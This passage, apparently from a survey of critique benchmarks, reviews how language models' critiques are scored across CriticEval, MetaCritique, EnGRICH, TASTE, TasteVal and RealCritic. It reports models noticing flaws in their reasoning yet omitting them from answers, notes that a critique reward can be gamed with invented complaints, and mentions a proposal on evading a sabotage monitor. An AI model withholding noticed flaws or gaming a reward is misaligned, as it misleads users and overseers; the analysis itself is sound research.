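"Detection" in these benchmarks means that the final answer mentions the flaw. A model that doesn't mention a flaw may have failed to recognize it, or may have recognized it and left it out. OpenAI's 2022 team had already suspected that models leave out flaws they recognize.

Comparing answers with and without an instruction to check the question gives a first estimate of how often models fail to mention a flaw because they can't find it. On PCBench, models missed about 34% of the flaws even when told to check, and raised about 26% without being told. They mentioned the remaining 41% only when told to check, so they could evidently find them. This doesn't show that the models were reluctant to mention these flaws, since a model that goes straight to solving the problem may never have looked for one.

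Comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer to the same unprompted question separates the two explanations. If the answer omits a flaw that the reasoning identifies, the model noticed the flaw. In MMPCBench, the reasoning of five models identified 47% of the flaws on average, but their answers mentioned only 28%. The share of flaws reported varied much more across models (15–40%) than the share noticed (42–51%).

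RPCBench has enough data to split the failures by type of flaw. The figures below, calculated from the published counts, cover about 31,000 responses from seven reasoning models.

| Type of flawed request | Noticed and raised | Noticed but not raised | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something needed | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Contradicts itself or the data | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| Relies on unavailable information | 86% | 12% | 2% |
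| Asks for something beyond the assistant's limits | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| All | 58% | 21% | 21% |

Overall, the models failed about equally often because they didn't notice the flaw and because they noticed it but didn't mention it in the answer. They nearly always noticed contradictions and unavailable information, so most failures there came from not mentioning the flaw. Most failures on requests that left something out came from not noticing the gap.

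The researchers report that models suppressed 73% of the flaws they noticed in incomplete requests, by far the highest rate for any type. This score is also conditional, since it covers only the 41% of these flaws that the models noticed. If the models reported everything they noticed, more than half of the flaws would still go unmentioned.

Some of these omissions may be reasonable. In one incomplete request, the user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and says it must support their weight and plates, but doesn't say how much that is. One bench has a listed limit of 600 pounds and the other has none. Many shop assistants would recommend the first without asking for the number. A model that detects the gap and does the same may have sensibly treated it as unimportant. R1's omission in the yarn question is harder to defend, because the user can't tell that the answer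 depends on ignoring one of the numbers.

A model's reluctance to correct a false claim also depends on the rest of the request. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine tasks such as writing a summary. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone and 10.0% inside tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus from 98.7% to 79.7%. The models could correct most of the claims, but the tasks also included an instruction discouraging unsolicited comments, so part of the drop comes from following that instruction.

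The same study looks for evidence that Qwen3.5-9B internally detects the error even when its response doesn't mention it. The model's internal representation of the false claim was almost identical in the two settings, and so was its uncertainty about the words. This is weak evidence that the model detected the error, because the identical wording might produce similar activity whether or not it did. An instruction to check facts recovered only 20.5% of the corrections this model had omitted.

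Giving a model more time to reason doesn't necessarily lead it to tell the user about the flaws it notices. On RPCBench, after adjusting for the model and the type of request, estimated detection in the reasoning rises from 58% when the reasoning is fairly short to 90% when it is very long. Detection in the answer rises only from 55% to 60%, so models don't mention most of the additional flaws they notice. In a small test on MMPCBench, however, the share of noticed flaws missing from Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers fell from 27% to 19% when researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

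## Comparing written critiques with expert ones: CriticEval

Most of the tests so far had a specific flaw for the critic to find, such as a planted bug or a false premise, but ordinary answers can have several flaws at once. For example, when a user asked how to make escargot, a small model said to put the snails in a container, cover them with a damp cloth and refrigerate them overnight. A critic could correctly object that the answer doesn't explain how to cook the snails, doesn't mention cleaning them, or lists no other ingredients. Two good critiques of this answer could therefore have almost nothing in common.

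One solution is to compare new critiques with a good critique of the same answer, called a reference critique. The score then depends on how good the reference is and on the judge that compares them, usually another language model.

### Nine tasks with reference critiques

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 35 models and nine tasks. Five tasks involve ordinary language: translation, summarization, question answering, general chat and responding safely to harmful requests. The other four are mathematics solved in words, mathematics solved with a program, and coding with and without the results of running the code.

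The benchmark covers four kinds of critique. In feedback, the critic describes the flaws in one answer and suggests improvements. In comparison, it explains which of two answers is better. In correction, it rewrites an answer using feedback, which is really a reviser's job. In meta-feedback, it scores another critic's feedback.

Models of different sizes wrote the answers. GPT-4 gave each answer a provisional score from 1 to 7, and people checked and adjusted the scores. The team then chose one low-, one medium- and one high-quality answer to each question, and added a correct answer for every task except coding with results.

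GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques, with access to the correct solutions in mathematics and coding, and human annotators revised them. The revision rate was about 25% for feedback, 35% for comparisons and 48% for corrections. In a trial, people who wrote critiques from scratch overlooked some obvious flaws. Writing all the critiques by hand would also have cost more than $28,000.

GPT-4 compared each new critique with the reference critique, explained its judgment and gave the new critique a score from 1 to 10. The instructions set the reference's score at 8 so that a better critique could score higher.

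### What the judge gains from a reference

Lan and colleagues had people score feedback and compared their scores with GPT-4's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100 when two sets of scores give the same ranking and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation with people was 66.2 when it had the reference and 47.3 when it didn't. The average for human annotators was 79.0. GPT-4 came closer to the human level on corrections (82 compared with 87) and comparisons (70 compared with 77).

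A reference helps only if the judge can use it. Adding one raised GPT-3.5-turbo's correlation by less than one point, to 17.3. Qwen-1.5-72B's correlation rose 17 points, but only to 39.0, which is lower than GPT-4's without a reference.

In one case, a user wanted a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and a model listed onions, carrots, cabbage and other ingredients over and over. The whole critique was "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided." GPT-4 scored this critique 8 without the reference critique and 2 with it, because the reference also mentioned the repetition and the missing instructions.

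Lan and colleagues present the lower score as more reasonable, but 2 seems harsh for a critique that identified the main problem. In another case, a user asked for music from the 1920s, and the answer suggested "King of the Jazz Band" and "In the Mood". The first isn't a recognizable song title, and the second was a hit from 1939. Qwen-72B-Chat's critique mentioned neither problem and suggested adding more background about both pieces. It also got a 2, so a correct but incomplete critique got the same score as one that missed every error.

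### MetaCritique: counting single claims

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, separate these two faults. Their method, MetaCritique, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. GPT-4 splits the new critique and the reference critique into single claims that make sense on their own.
3. It checks each claim in the new critique against the facts and the reference answer. Precision is the share of these claims that are true.
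4. It checks whether the new critique covers each claim in the reference critique. Recall is the share that it covers.

Suppose the reference critique of the 1920s answer makes three claims: "In the Mood" is not from the 1920s, "King of the Jazz Band" is not a known song, and the answer should list real songs from that decade. A new critique also makes three claims: "In the Mood" is not from the 1920s, it is a waltz, and the answer doesn't name any performers. The claim about the waltz is false and the other two are true, so precision is 2/3. Only one of the three reference claims appears in the new critique, so recall is 1/3. The F1 score is 2 × (2/3 × 1/3) / (2/3 + 1/3) = 44%.

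By this method, the one-sentence critique of the koldskål recipe would have perfect precision and low recall.

To test MetaCritique, Sun and colleagues had graduate students label the claims in critiques of 100 answers. GPT-4's labels were right 85–89% of the time, about as often as another student's. The F1 scores from GPT-4's labels correlated with the students' scores at 0.84 for critiques written by people and 0.89 for critiques written by models. When GPT-4 instead rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

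This comparison favors MetaCritique because the students' scores came from the same formula, GPT-4 references and lists of claims. The high correlations therefore show that GPT-4 can label claims much as people do, but not that F1 measures what people value in a critique.

The ranking of critics gives some reason to doubt that it does. Human critiques had the highest precision, 83%, but their recall was only 61%. Their average F1 of 64 put them below GPT-3.5 at 69 and the trained critic Auto-J at 71. They contained 3.3 claims on average, while GPT-4's references contained 7.0. A person who points out only the decisive flaw will score lower than a model that makes every point GPT-4 would have made.

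### Larger critics and trained critics

The models in CriticEval date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Within each family, larger models wrote better feedback:

| Family | Feedback score by size |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.4 (7B), 3.7 (13B), 4.1 (70B) |
| Qwen | 4.1 (7B), 4.8 (14B), 5.6 (72B) |
| InternLM2 | 5.2 (7B), 6.0 (20B) |

GPT-3.5-turbo scored 5.2 and GPT-4-turbo scored 7.8. Scores differed more between model families than within them, and the smallest InternLM2 model beat the largest Llama 2 model by more than a point.

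Lan and colleagues' feedback scores hardly support their claim that critics trained from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 significantly outperform the 70-billion-parameter version. The 70B model scored 4.12, while the three trained critics scored 4.21, 4.12 and 3.31. Two of the critics beat the 13B model without critic training, which scored 3.70.

Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) compare model sizes more cleanly in *CritiqueLLM*. They trained three sizes of one Chinese model, ChatGLM-2, on critiques by GPT-4. Each critic scored answers and explained its scores, either with or without seeing a reference answer (a good answer to the question, not a critique). The table shows the correlation between the critics' scores and people's scores on 2,000 answers by eight models.

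| Critic | Single answers, with reference answer | Single answers, without | Average scores of the eight models, with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 12B | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| 66B | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 6B critic with a reference answer did as well as the 66B critic without one, so the reference answer made up for an elevenfold difference in size. This fits the finding that critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers.

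In the last column, the small critics look nearly as good as the large one because averaging over 250 questions cancels most of a critic's errors and there are only eight models to rank. The difference was clearer in the written explanations, where annotators preferred the 66B critic's to the smaller critics' by a fairly large margin.

### Which work is hardest to criticize

In CriticEval, models averaged 4.9 for feedback on the five language tasks and 3.2 on mathematics and coding. The hardest task was coding without execution results, where they averaged 2.8, and the average rose to 3.1 when they could see the results. The higher scores on language tasks may come partly from the reference critiques, because GPT-4 had the correct solutions when it drafted those for mathematics and code.

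Meta-feedback, in which models score other critics' feedback, showed the opposite pattern. The correlation between the average model's scores and people's scores was 23 in mathematics and coding, but only 3 in the language tasks. A critique of a calculation is usually right or wrong, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how useful a comment on a chat answer is. GPT-4 was a much better judge than the average model, but scores may still be least reliable on the tasks where critics scored highest.

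Good answers were harder to criticize than bad ones. Average feedback scores were 5.1 for low-quality answers, 4.8 for medium and 4.7 for high. Annotators classed three-quarters of the flaws in low-quality answers as obvious, compared with a fifth of those in high-quality answers, where nearly half were subtle. The differences in score are small, but they agree with both CriticBench studies, in which critics did better on answers by weaker models.

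Medium-quality answers were the hardest to correct. In mathematics and coding, models corrected 41% of them, compared with 46% of low-quality and 45% of high-quality answers. Medium-quality answers most often had complex flaws, such as errors of logic, which can be hard to fix even after a critic has found them.

### EnGRICH: learning from human critiques

A comparison can be right for the wrong reason, as Tang and colleagues' audit found for verdicts on single answers. In one CriticEval case, InternLM-7B-Chat compared two Chinese translations of a sentence about a suite for clarinet, violin and piano. The first translated "clarinet" as "flute", while the second translated it as "trombone" and also changed "suite" to "quartet". The model correctly preferred the first, but it accepted "flute" as the right word.

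This matters for training generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and pick the better one, providing the scores for training other models. Developers usually reward them only for picking correctly. A random pick is right half the time, so this training also reinforces some bad critiques.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reward the critique as well. They had 60,000 pairs of answers with a known preference, but human critiques for only 12,000 of them. They used these critiques to train a helper model that lists up to five key points a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the score is:

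Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With two matched and two missing points, the score is 4/6, or 67%. If the critic misstates the other two points instead of omitting them, the score drops to 4/8, or 50%. The model scores 1 + ½ × Keypoint-F1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, however good its critique is.

GPT-5.5 tested the trained models by comparing their critiques with human ones. It matched the individual claims in each pair of critiques and calculated an F1 score. It also compared only the key arguments, those strong enough to justify the choice on their own, and counted a critique as unreliable if their F1 was 0.5 or less.

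With Google's Gemma3-12B as the starting model, the F1 for individual claims was 19.4, and 17% of correct picks came with an unreliable critique. Without the reward for critiques, the F1 fell to 15.0 and the share of unreliable critiques rose to 26%. Accuracy on the same dataset fell only from 77.7% to 76.7%, so scoring only the picks would have largely hidden the difference.

An F1 of 19.4 seems inconsistent with the finding, by a different method, that 83% of the critiques behind correct picks are reliable. The likely explanation is that models and people often agree on the decisive arguments but mention different minor points, so the same critiques can look poor or good depending on whether the minor points count.

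### Valid points that the reference lacks

Additional claims affect the three claim-based scores differently. Suppose a critique of the 1920s answer makes only one claim, that "In the Mood" is not from that decade, while the reference still makes three. The table shows how adding another claim to the critique affects each score.

| Critique | MetaCritique F1 | Claim-matching F1 | Keypoint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
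| The shared claim only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Adds a valid point that the reference lacks | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Adds a false claim that the reference doesn't address | 40% | 40% | 50% |

Claim matching divides twice the number of matches by the total number of claims in both critiques, so it penalizes a valid new point as much as a false one. MetaCritique penalizes only the false claim, because its precision score is based on checking claims against the facts. Keypoint-F1 ignores both, since it counts only the points on its list. A model in training could therefore add invented complaints without lowering its Keypoint-F1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing better work.

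A valid point that the reference lacks adds little or nothing to these three scores. It can raise a MetaCritique score only if the critique also makes false claims, because it then improves precision. In the earlier waltz example, the remark about performers raises F1 from 40% to 44%. CriticEval's judge could in principle reward such a point more, since it may score a critique above 8, but it would have to recognize the point's value without help from the reference. Sun and colleagues concede that recall is unsuitable for creative tasks, where good suggestions vary too much to collect them all.

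The problem gets worse as critics improve, because a critic better than whoever wrote the reference will make more valid points that the reference lacks. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4's drafts inevitably influenced their annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat. The references are therefore likely to miss flaws that GPT-4 overlooked. Lan and colleagues planned to replace references whenever a newer model wrote a better critique.

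### Whether the judge rewards style

A model that judges critiques may give higher scores to those that are long, fluent, or similar to its own writing. Lan and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of a model's critiques and its scores. But they compared averages for whole models, which can't show whether GPT-4 would score the longer of two equally good critiques of the same answer higher. Li and colleagues report that critiques from their method were about as long as those from competing methods, so length probably doesn't explain their method's better scores.

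It is harder to rule out that critiques score higher when they resemble the judge's own writing. In CriticEval, GPT-4 drafted the references, judged the critiques and was one of the critics tested. Its feedback scored 7.8, just below the 8 assigned to the references, but that score may be partly inflated because GPT-4 was judging its own output.

Ke and colleagues measured a related bias in how critics score answers from their own model family. People gave ChatGLM's answers 4.8 on average and GPT-4's answers 6.6. The 6B critic, itself a version of ChatGLM, overrated ChatGLM's answers by 1.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.4. The 66B critic overrated them by 1.0 and 0.7. Ke and colleagues conclude that larger critics favor their own family less. However, a weak critic that gives similar scores to everything would also overrate the worse answers, which were ChatGLM's. That doesn't explain GPT-4's scores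 as a judge, because it overrated its own answers by 1.3 points and ChatGLM's by 0.9, although its own were better.

Li and colleagues also had other models revise answers using the critiques, because comparing a critique with a reference doesn't show whether anyone can act on it. The critiques from EnGRICH led to the largest improvements.

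## Agreement with researchers on which proposal is better: TASTE

Comparing two written critiques means deciding whether they make the same points. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) avoids this by scoring only a model's choice between two proposals for AI safety research. The model reads both and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. It also writes a justification of about 100 words, but this doesn't affect its score.

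One of the proposals is about software that monitors an AI model for sabotage. The experiment would test whether the model evades the monitoring better after seeing records of its own earlier monitored work than after reading a description of the monitoring. Unlike a paper with a planted error, this proposal has no specific error to find. A researcher has to judge whether the answer would matter and whether the experiment could provide it. The ability to do this is often called research taste.

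### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have motivated them, and the team added others. For each of the 45 questions in the final set, the model drafted 80 new proposals, and a series of mostly automated filters reduced them to three.

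Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals. A score of 1 meant the proposal was typical of a language model, and a 5 meant it was comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

Baig and colleagues compared researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question. Before discussion, these preferences matched 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement between researchers who had not talked to each other, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for preferences that a researcher had marked as strongly confident after discussion.

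The team therefore kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the label. Allowing the two proposals in a pair to come from different questions produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, including 74 whose proposals came from different questions.

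These pairs draw on few people and few proposals. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. Four proposals account for 40 of the pairs.

### How the team estimated the human score

To estimate how well researchers would do on these pairs, the team compared each label with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeler. This is easy when both proposals answer the same question. When they answer different questions, often no other researcher had scored both, so the team drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal and counted the higher-scoring one as preferred.

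Suppose proposal A is labeled better than proposal B, and that two outside researchers gave A scores of 4 and 2, while two gave B scores of 3 and 2. Of the four ways to draw one score for each proposal, two favor A, one favors B and one is a tie. The team leaves out ties, so agreement is two out of three, or 67%.

Agreement was 77.4% over 85 pairs, excluding seven ties. Other ways of limiting each proposal to ten pairs would have given agreement between 70% and 82%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. However, the team tested its filters by how much they raised agreement in the same scores, which may have made the 77.4% somewhat too high.

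### Scores near chance

TASTE tested 19 models at their highest reasoning effort and averaged the results over both orders of the proposals. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with researchers 60% of the time. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's score is uncertain too:

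standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 5.1 percentage points

This gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, which is entirely below 77% but barely excludes chance. If 19 models all guessed at random, the best would score about 60% on average. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the pairs as independent. A model that misjudges one of the four most common proposals could get up to ten pairs wrong, which would lower its score by 11 points.

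Still, Fable 5 probably has some skill. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which even the best of 19 random guessers would be very unlikely to do. Combined with its overall score, this implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answers its question, but Baig and colleagues found that models did so anyway. This focus seemed to drive 42% of their predictions for same-question pairs and 5% for different-question pairs. When the team hid the question, accuracy on same-question pairs rose by 17 points.

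### Reading time, effort and discussion

Readers on an online forum questioned whether the comparison with humans was fair. One argued that neither side had made a serious effort, since the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes each.

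More effort seems to help Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum. But it was the only one of five models to improve both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time, so more reasoning may not help the others. Web search might help with some pairs, since the team analyzed the researchers' discussions and attributed 9% of disagreements to someone not knowing about earlier work.

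Another reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. A member of the team replied that raising a model's reasoning effort is a more principled way to give it extra computation than staging a discussion, and that a capable reasoning model should use the extra effort better. But the team member accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

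The paper's figures support this qualification. For strongly confident preferences between proposals from different questions, with scores at least two points apart, agreement was 59% before discussion and 79% after. Fable 5's agreement on such pairs was 69%, halfway between the two. The comparison is rough because the 59% comes from a different set of labels, but it gives little reason to think a researcher working alone would have beaten Fable 5.

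### What agreement measures when nobody knows the answer

In 17% of the cases where researchers disagreed, one of them had misread the proposal, which a discussion can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and only running the experiment would show whether either was right. In another 21%, they disagreed about how important, novel or tractable the proposal was, or how to weigh these qualities, and there may be no right answer.

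Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently identifies it with probability a. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If agreement is 77%, a is about 87%, so about 13% of the labels would be wrong. A perfect judge would then score only about 87% on TASTE, and a model that scores 60% would pick the proposal that is actually better about 64% of the time.

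But researchers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they all overrate a fashionable technique, they will agree more often than they are right, and a model that doesn't share the mistake will lose points. A low score on TASTE could therefore mean either that a model has poor judgment or that it disagrees with researchers for good reasons. The second explanation seems unlikely for current models, because reversing the order of the proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

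Expert opinion can also change after seeing results. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) cites a study in which experts rated research ideas by language models as more novel than ideas by people. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

One alternative is to use a paper's later success as the standard. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten models score 300 published papers in six fields. Its "gold standard" is a weighted sum of seven scores computed mostly from bibliographic data. Citations have a weight of 29.5%, journal prestige 15.3%, and the number of authors and countries 10.1%. A 1998 physics paper on cooling trapped atoms gets 46 out of 100, partly because it scores only 14 for the number of authors and countries. With the maximum score for that component, it would get 55.

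Gao and colleagues derived the weights from how well each score predicted citations and journal prestige for 998 quantum physics papers, then applied them unchanged to fields such as medicine and finance. Models generally did better when they could query databases of citations and authors. Those databases contain the data behind the index, which suggests that the benchmark partly measures the ability to look things up. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a forum post about an earlier benchmark, used the rate at which papers gain citations as its measure and described that measure as flawed.

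*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) instead had models write proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This tests whether models can predict what researchers will do, which may differ from what researchers should do.

### Agents that rank their own experiments

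Running the proposed experiments gives better evidence than opinions or citations do. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for five small experiments based on each paper. Each model worked once as a single agent and once as a team. Before any experiment ran, the agent ranked its five proposals and estimated the probability that each result would pass a threshold it had set. Another model then tried to run all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three model auditors judged them.

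The agents had plenty of good ideas but were less good at picking the best ones. The auditors and two models that checked for earlier work rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. An agent's top choice was the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But there was no clear evidence that this was better than taking the experiment the agent wrote first (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% interval −8 to 15). The top choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

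The agents' forecasts were somewhat better. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold, 0 if not), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the average pass rate on the other papers. However, a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well, so the agent's own reading and literature search apparently did not improve its forecasts.

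Passing the threshold doesn't mean an idea is good, though. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. Model reviewers rated all four results as supporting the hypothesis.

Kanke had no human baseline, so researchers might also have ranked their own proposals poorly. The auditors' judgments of value are another weak point, because two of the three auditors were among the models being tested, and all three saw the results before judging whether an experiment had been worth running.

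### TasteVal: choosing experiments with feedback

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that a model can choose experiments more efficiently than experts. They gave models eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data or making a model robust to adversarial prompts. Each model described experiments in words, and the same coding agent ran them and reported the results. The model could use those results to design the next experiment, until it had used 40 hours on one GPU or 120 hours had passed.

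At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. For example, if the expert finishes with a score after 40 hours that the model reaches after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

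This is consistent with TASTE, because the two tests measure different abilities. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and the model has to find a good solution. It can try an idea, see that it fails and move on, so even a model with mediocre first guesses could do well if it learns quickly from results. In TASTE, the model has to judge which problem and approach are more promising without seeing any results. TASTE also scores models on their agreement with researchers, while a model that disagrees with every expert can still get a high score in TasteVal if its experiments work.

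Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, but it was about as efficient as the experts on four of the TasteVal problems, with a multiplier of 1.12.

The models in TasteVal were weaker at some parts of research that resemble critique. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later dismissed improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. The models also relied mostly on known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions, and it found none with a structural component that was new to the literature.

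They also tested two models without showing them the scores or how the scoring worked, which is closer to the situation in TASTE. On the same four problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the baseline had seen their scores, so we don't know how much hiding the scores would have slowed people down.

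## Whether a critique improves the next draft: RealCritic and its successors

When a question has a known answer, researchers can judge a critique by the correction that follows it. In the RealCritic benchmark, Tang and colleagues count a critique as good if the corrected answer is right, and they don't score the objections it makes. In one problem, Shawn can mow a lawn in 24 minutes, Dennis and Edward need 48 minutes each, and the model has to work out how many lawns the three can mow together in two hours. A model calculated that Dennis and Edward would mow 2.5 lawns each, rounded both down to 2, added Shawn's 5 and answered 9. When it critiqued this solution, it objected to the rounding, because the three are working together and a half-mown lawn counts towards the total. It then added up their mowing rates and got 10, which is the right answer, so the critique counts as good.

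### Eight tasks and three settings

RealCritic contains 2,093 worked solutions, about half with correct answers. The questions come from five existing math datasets, ranging from school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems, and three existing multiple-choice datasets, mostly about science. Six open-weight models wrote the solutions. When several models got a question wrong, Tang and colleagues kept the strongest model's solution, since weak models often give a wrong answer with hardly any reasoning to criticize. For correct answers, they preferred weaker models' solutions, whose steps are often vague or faulty.

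The critic goes through a solution step by step, stops at the first error and rewrites the solution from there. It critiques one of the collected solutions in the cross-critique setting and its own first answer in the self-critique setting. A third setting has several rounds, and each new prompt asks the model whether it is sure its critique is correct.

Tang and colleagues justified the new method with an audit of Lin and colleagues' CriticBench, which scores only a critique's verdict. Qwen2.5-72B critiqued solutions to 100 math problems from that benchmark, and graduate students judged the critiques. Tang and colleagues report that about 30% of the poor critiques passed as good, but by their own counts the figure is 86%. Poor critiques made up 30.1% of the total, and poor critiques with the right verdict made up 26.0%. The reported 30% seems to be the share of passing critiques that were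 poor (26.0/81.3, or 32%).

The 32% is also the more reliable number. When a verdict was wrong, the students called the critique poor only if it contradicted its own verdict. A critique that approved every step of a wrong solution therefore counted as good, which probably explains most of the critiques rated good despite a wrong verdict. If every critique with a wrong verdict were counted as poor, scoring by verdict would have passed 58% of the poor critiques instead of 86%.

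### Classic models and a reasoning model

The table shows the average accuracy over the eight sets. Only o1-mini had training in reasoning at length.

| Model | First answer | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
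| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique made all five classic models' answers worse on average, while it improved o1-mini's by 3.3 points. But o1-mini started with unusually low scores on two of the sets, getting 68% on ARC, a fairly easy science test where the others got 87–94%, and 20% on College Math, where the others got 40–46%. Self-critique raised these scores to 88% and 44%, about where the other models had started. Without these two sets, o1-mini's average change is −2.9 points, slightly worse than Mistral Large's −2.1.

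There is still some evidence that o1-mini was better at self-critique in math. It gained 5 to 13 points on each of the other four math sets, while no classic model gained more than 1.5 points on any of them. Its losses came from the two harder multiple-choice sets, GPQA (23 points) and MMLU-STEM (28 points), where every other model also lost accuracy. The prompt described every question as a math problem, which may have contributed to these losses.

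More rounds of critique mostly didn't help. Llama, Mistral and the math version of Qwen got steadily worse, Qwen2.5-72B stayed about the same, and o1-mini kept its gains.

### What solving the problem afresh would score

In the cross-critique setting, a critic that leaves every solution unchanged scores 50%. Tang and colleagues use this as the baseline, and all six models beat it on average. But a critic could also ignore the solution and answer the question itself, and the first column of the table shows each model's score when it does this. Four of the six models would have scored higher that way, by between 0.2 points (Llama) and 8.9 points (Qwen2.5-72B-Math).

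Neither GPT-4o nor Llama beat both of these simple strategies on any of the eight sets, while o1-mini beat both on five. On olympiad problems, for example, o1-mini scored 57.3%, compared with 49.4% when it solved the problems itself and 50% for leaving the solutions unchanged, so reading the solutions apparently helped it.

These averages can't show how often a critic solved a problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent critics from doing this by telling them to copy the steps before the error and continue from there. They also designed a check in which another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rejects responses that solve the problem before critiquing, or that find an error but write an independent solution instead of fixing it. People reviewed a sample of 100 responses and found that 98% followed the required format, so the team left the check out of the standard test.

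That seems too optimistic, because the check can detect only what appears in the response. A critic can solve the problem itself, compare the answers, and then present the difference as a step-by-step critique.

A more convincing control is to change only the critique. Kim and colleagues did this for writing tasks, which have no right answer. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts four times, each time with different feedback, and an automatic evaluator scored the results out of 100.

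| What the reviser received | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| A request to improve the draft, with no critique | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A critique of some other draft | 0.55 |
| A critique of this draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the improvement in the last row would have happened without a critique. The other 1.8 points depend on the critique's comments about the specific draft, since drafts improved less with the same critic's critiques of other drafts than with no critique.

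The critic in this experiment was a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model. When the much larger gpt-oss-120B, which had no such training, wrote the critiques, the drafts improved by 1.49 points, but about two-thirds of that gain would have occurred without a critique. OpenAI's 2022 team had similarly found that revising a summary with a critique was hardly better than revising it without one. A study that reports only the improvement after a critique can therefore credit the critic with substantial gains that the reviser would have made alone.

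### Larger critics and larger revisers

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the critic and the reviser separately, using 1,000 writing tasks. The table shows four of their nine comparisons, in which the smaller reviser always had 8 billion parameters. All figures are changes on a 10-point scale.

| What changed | Quality of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the draft |
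|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 critic, 8B to 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Llama critic, 8B to 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
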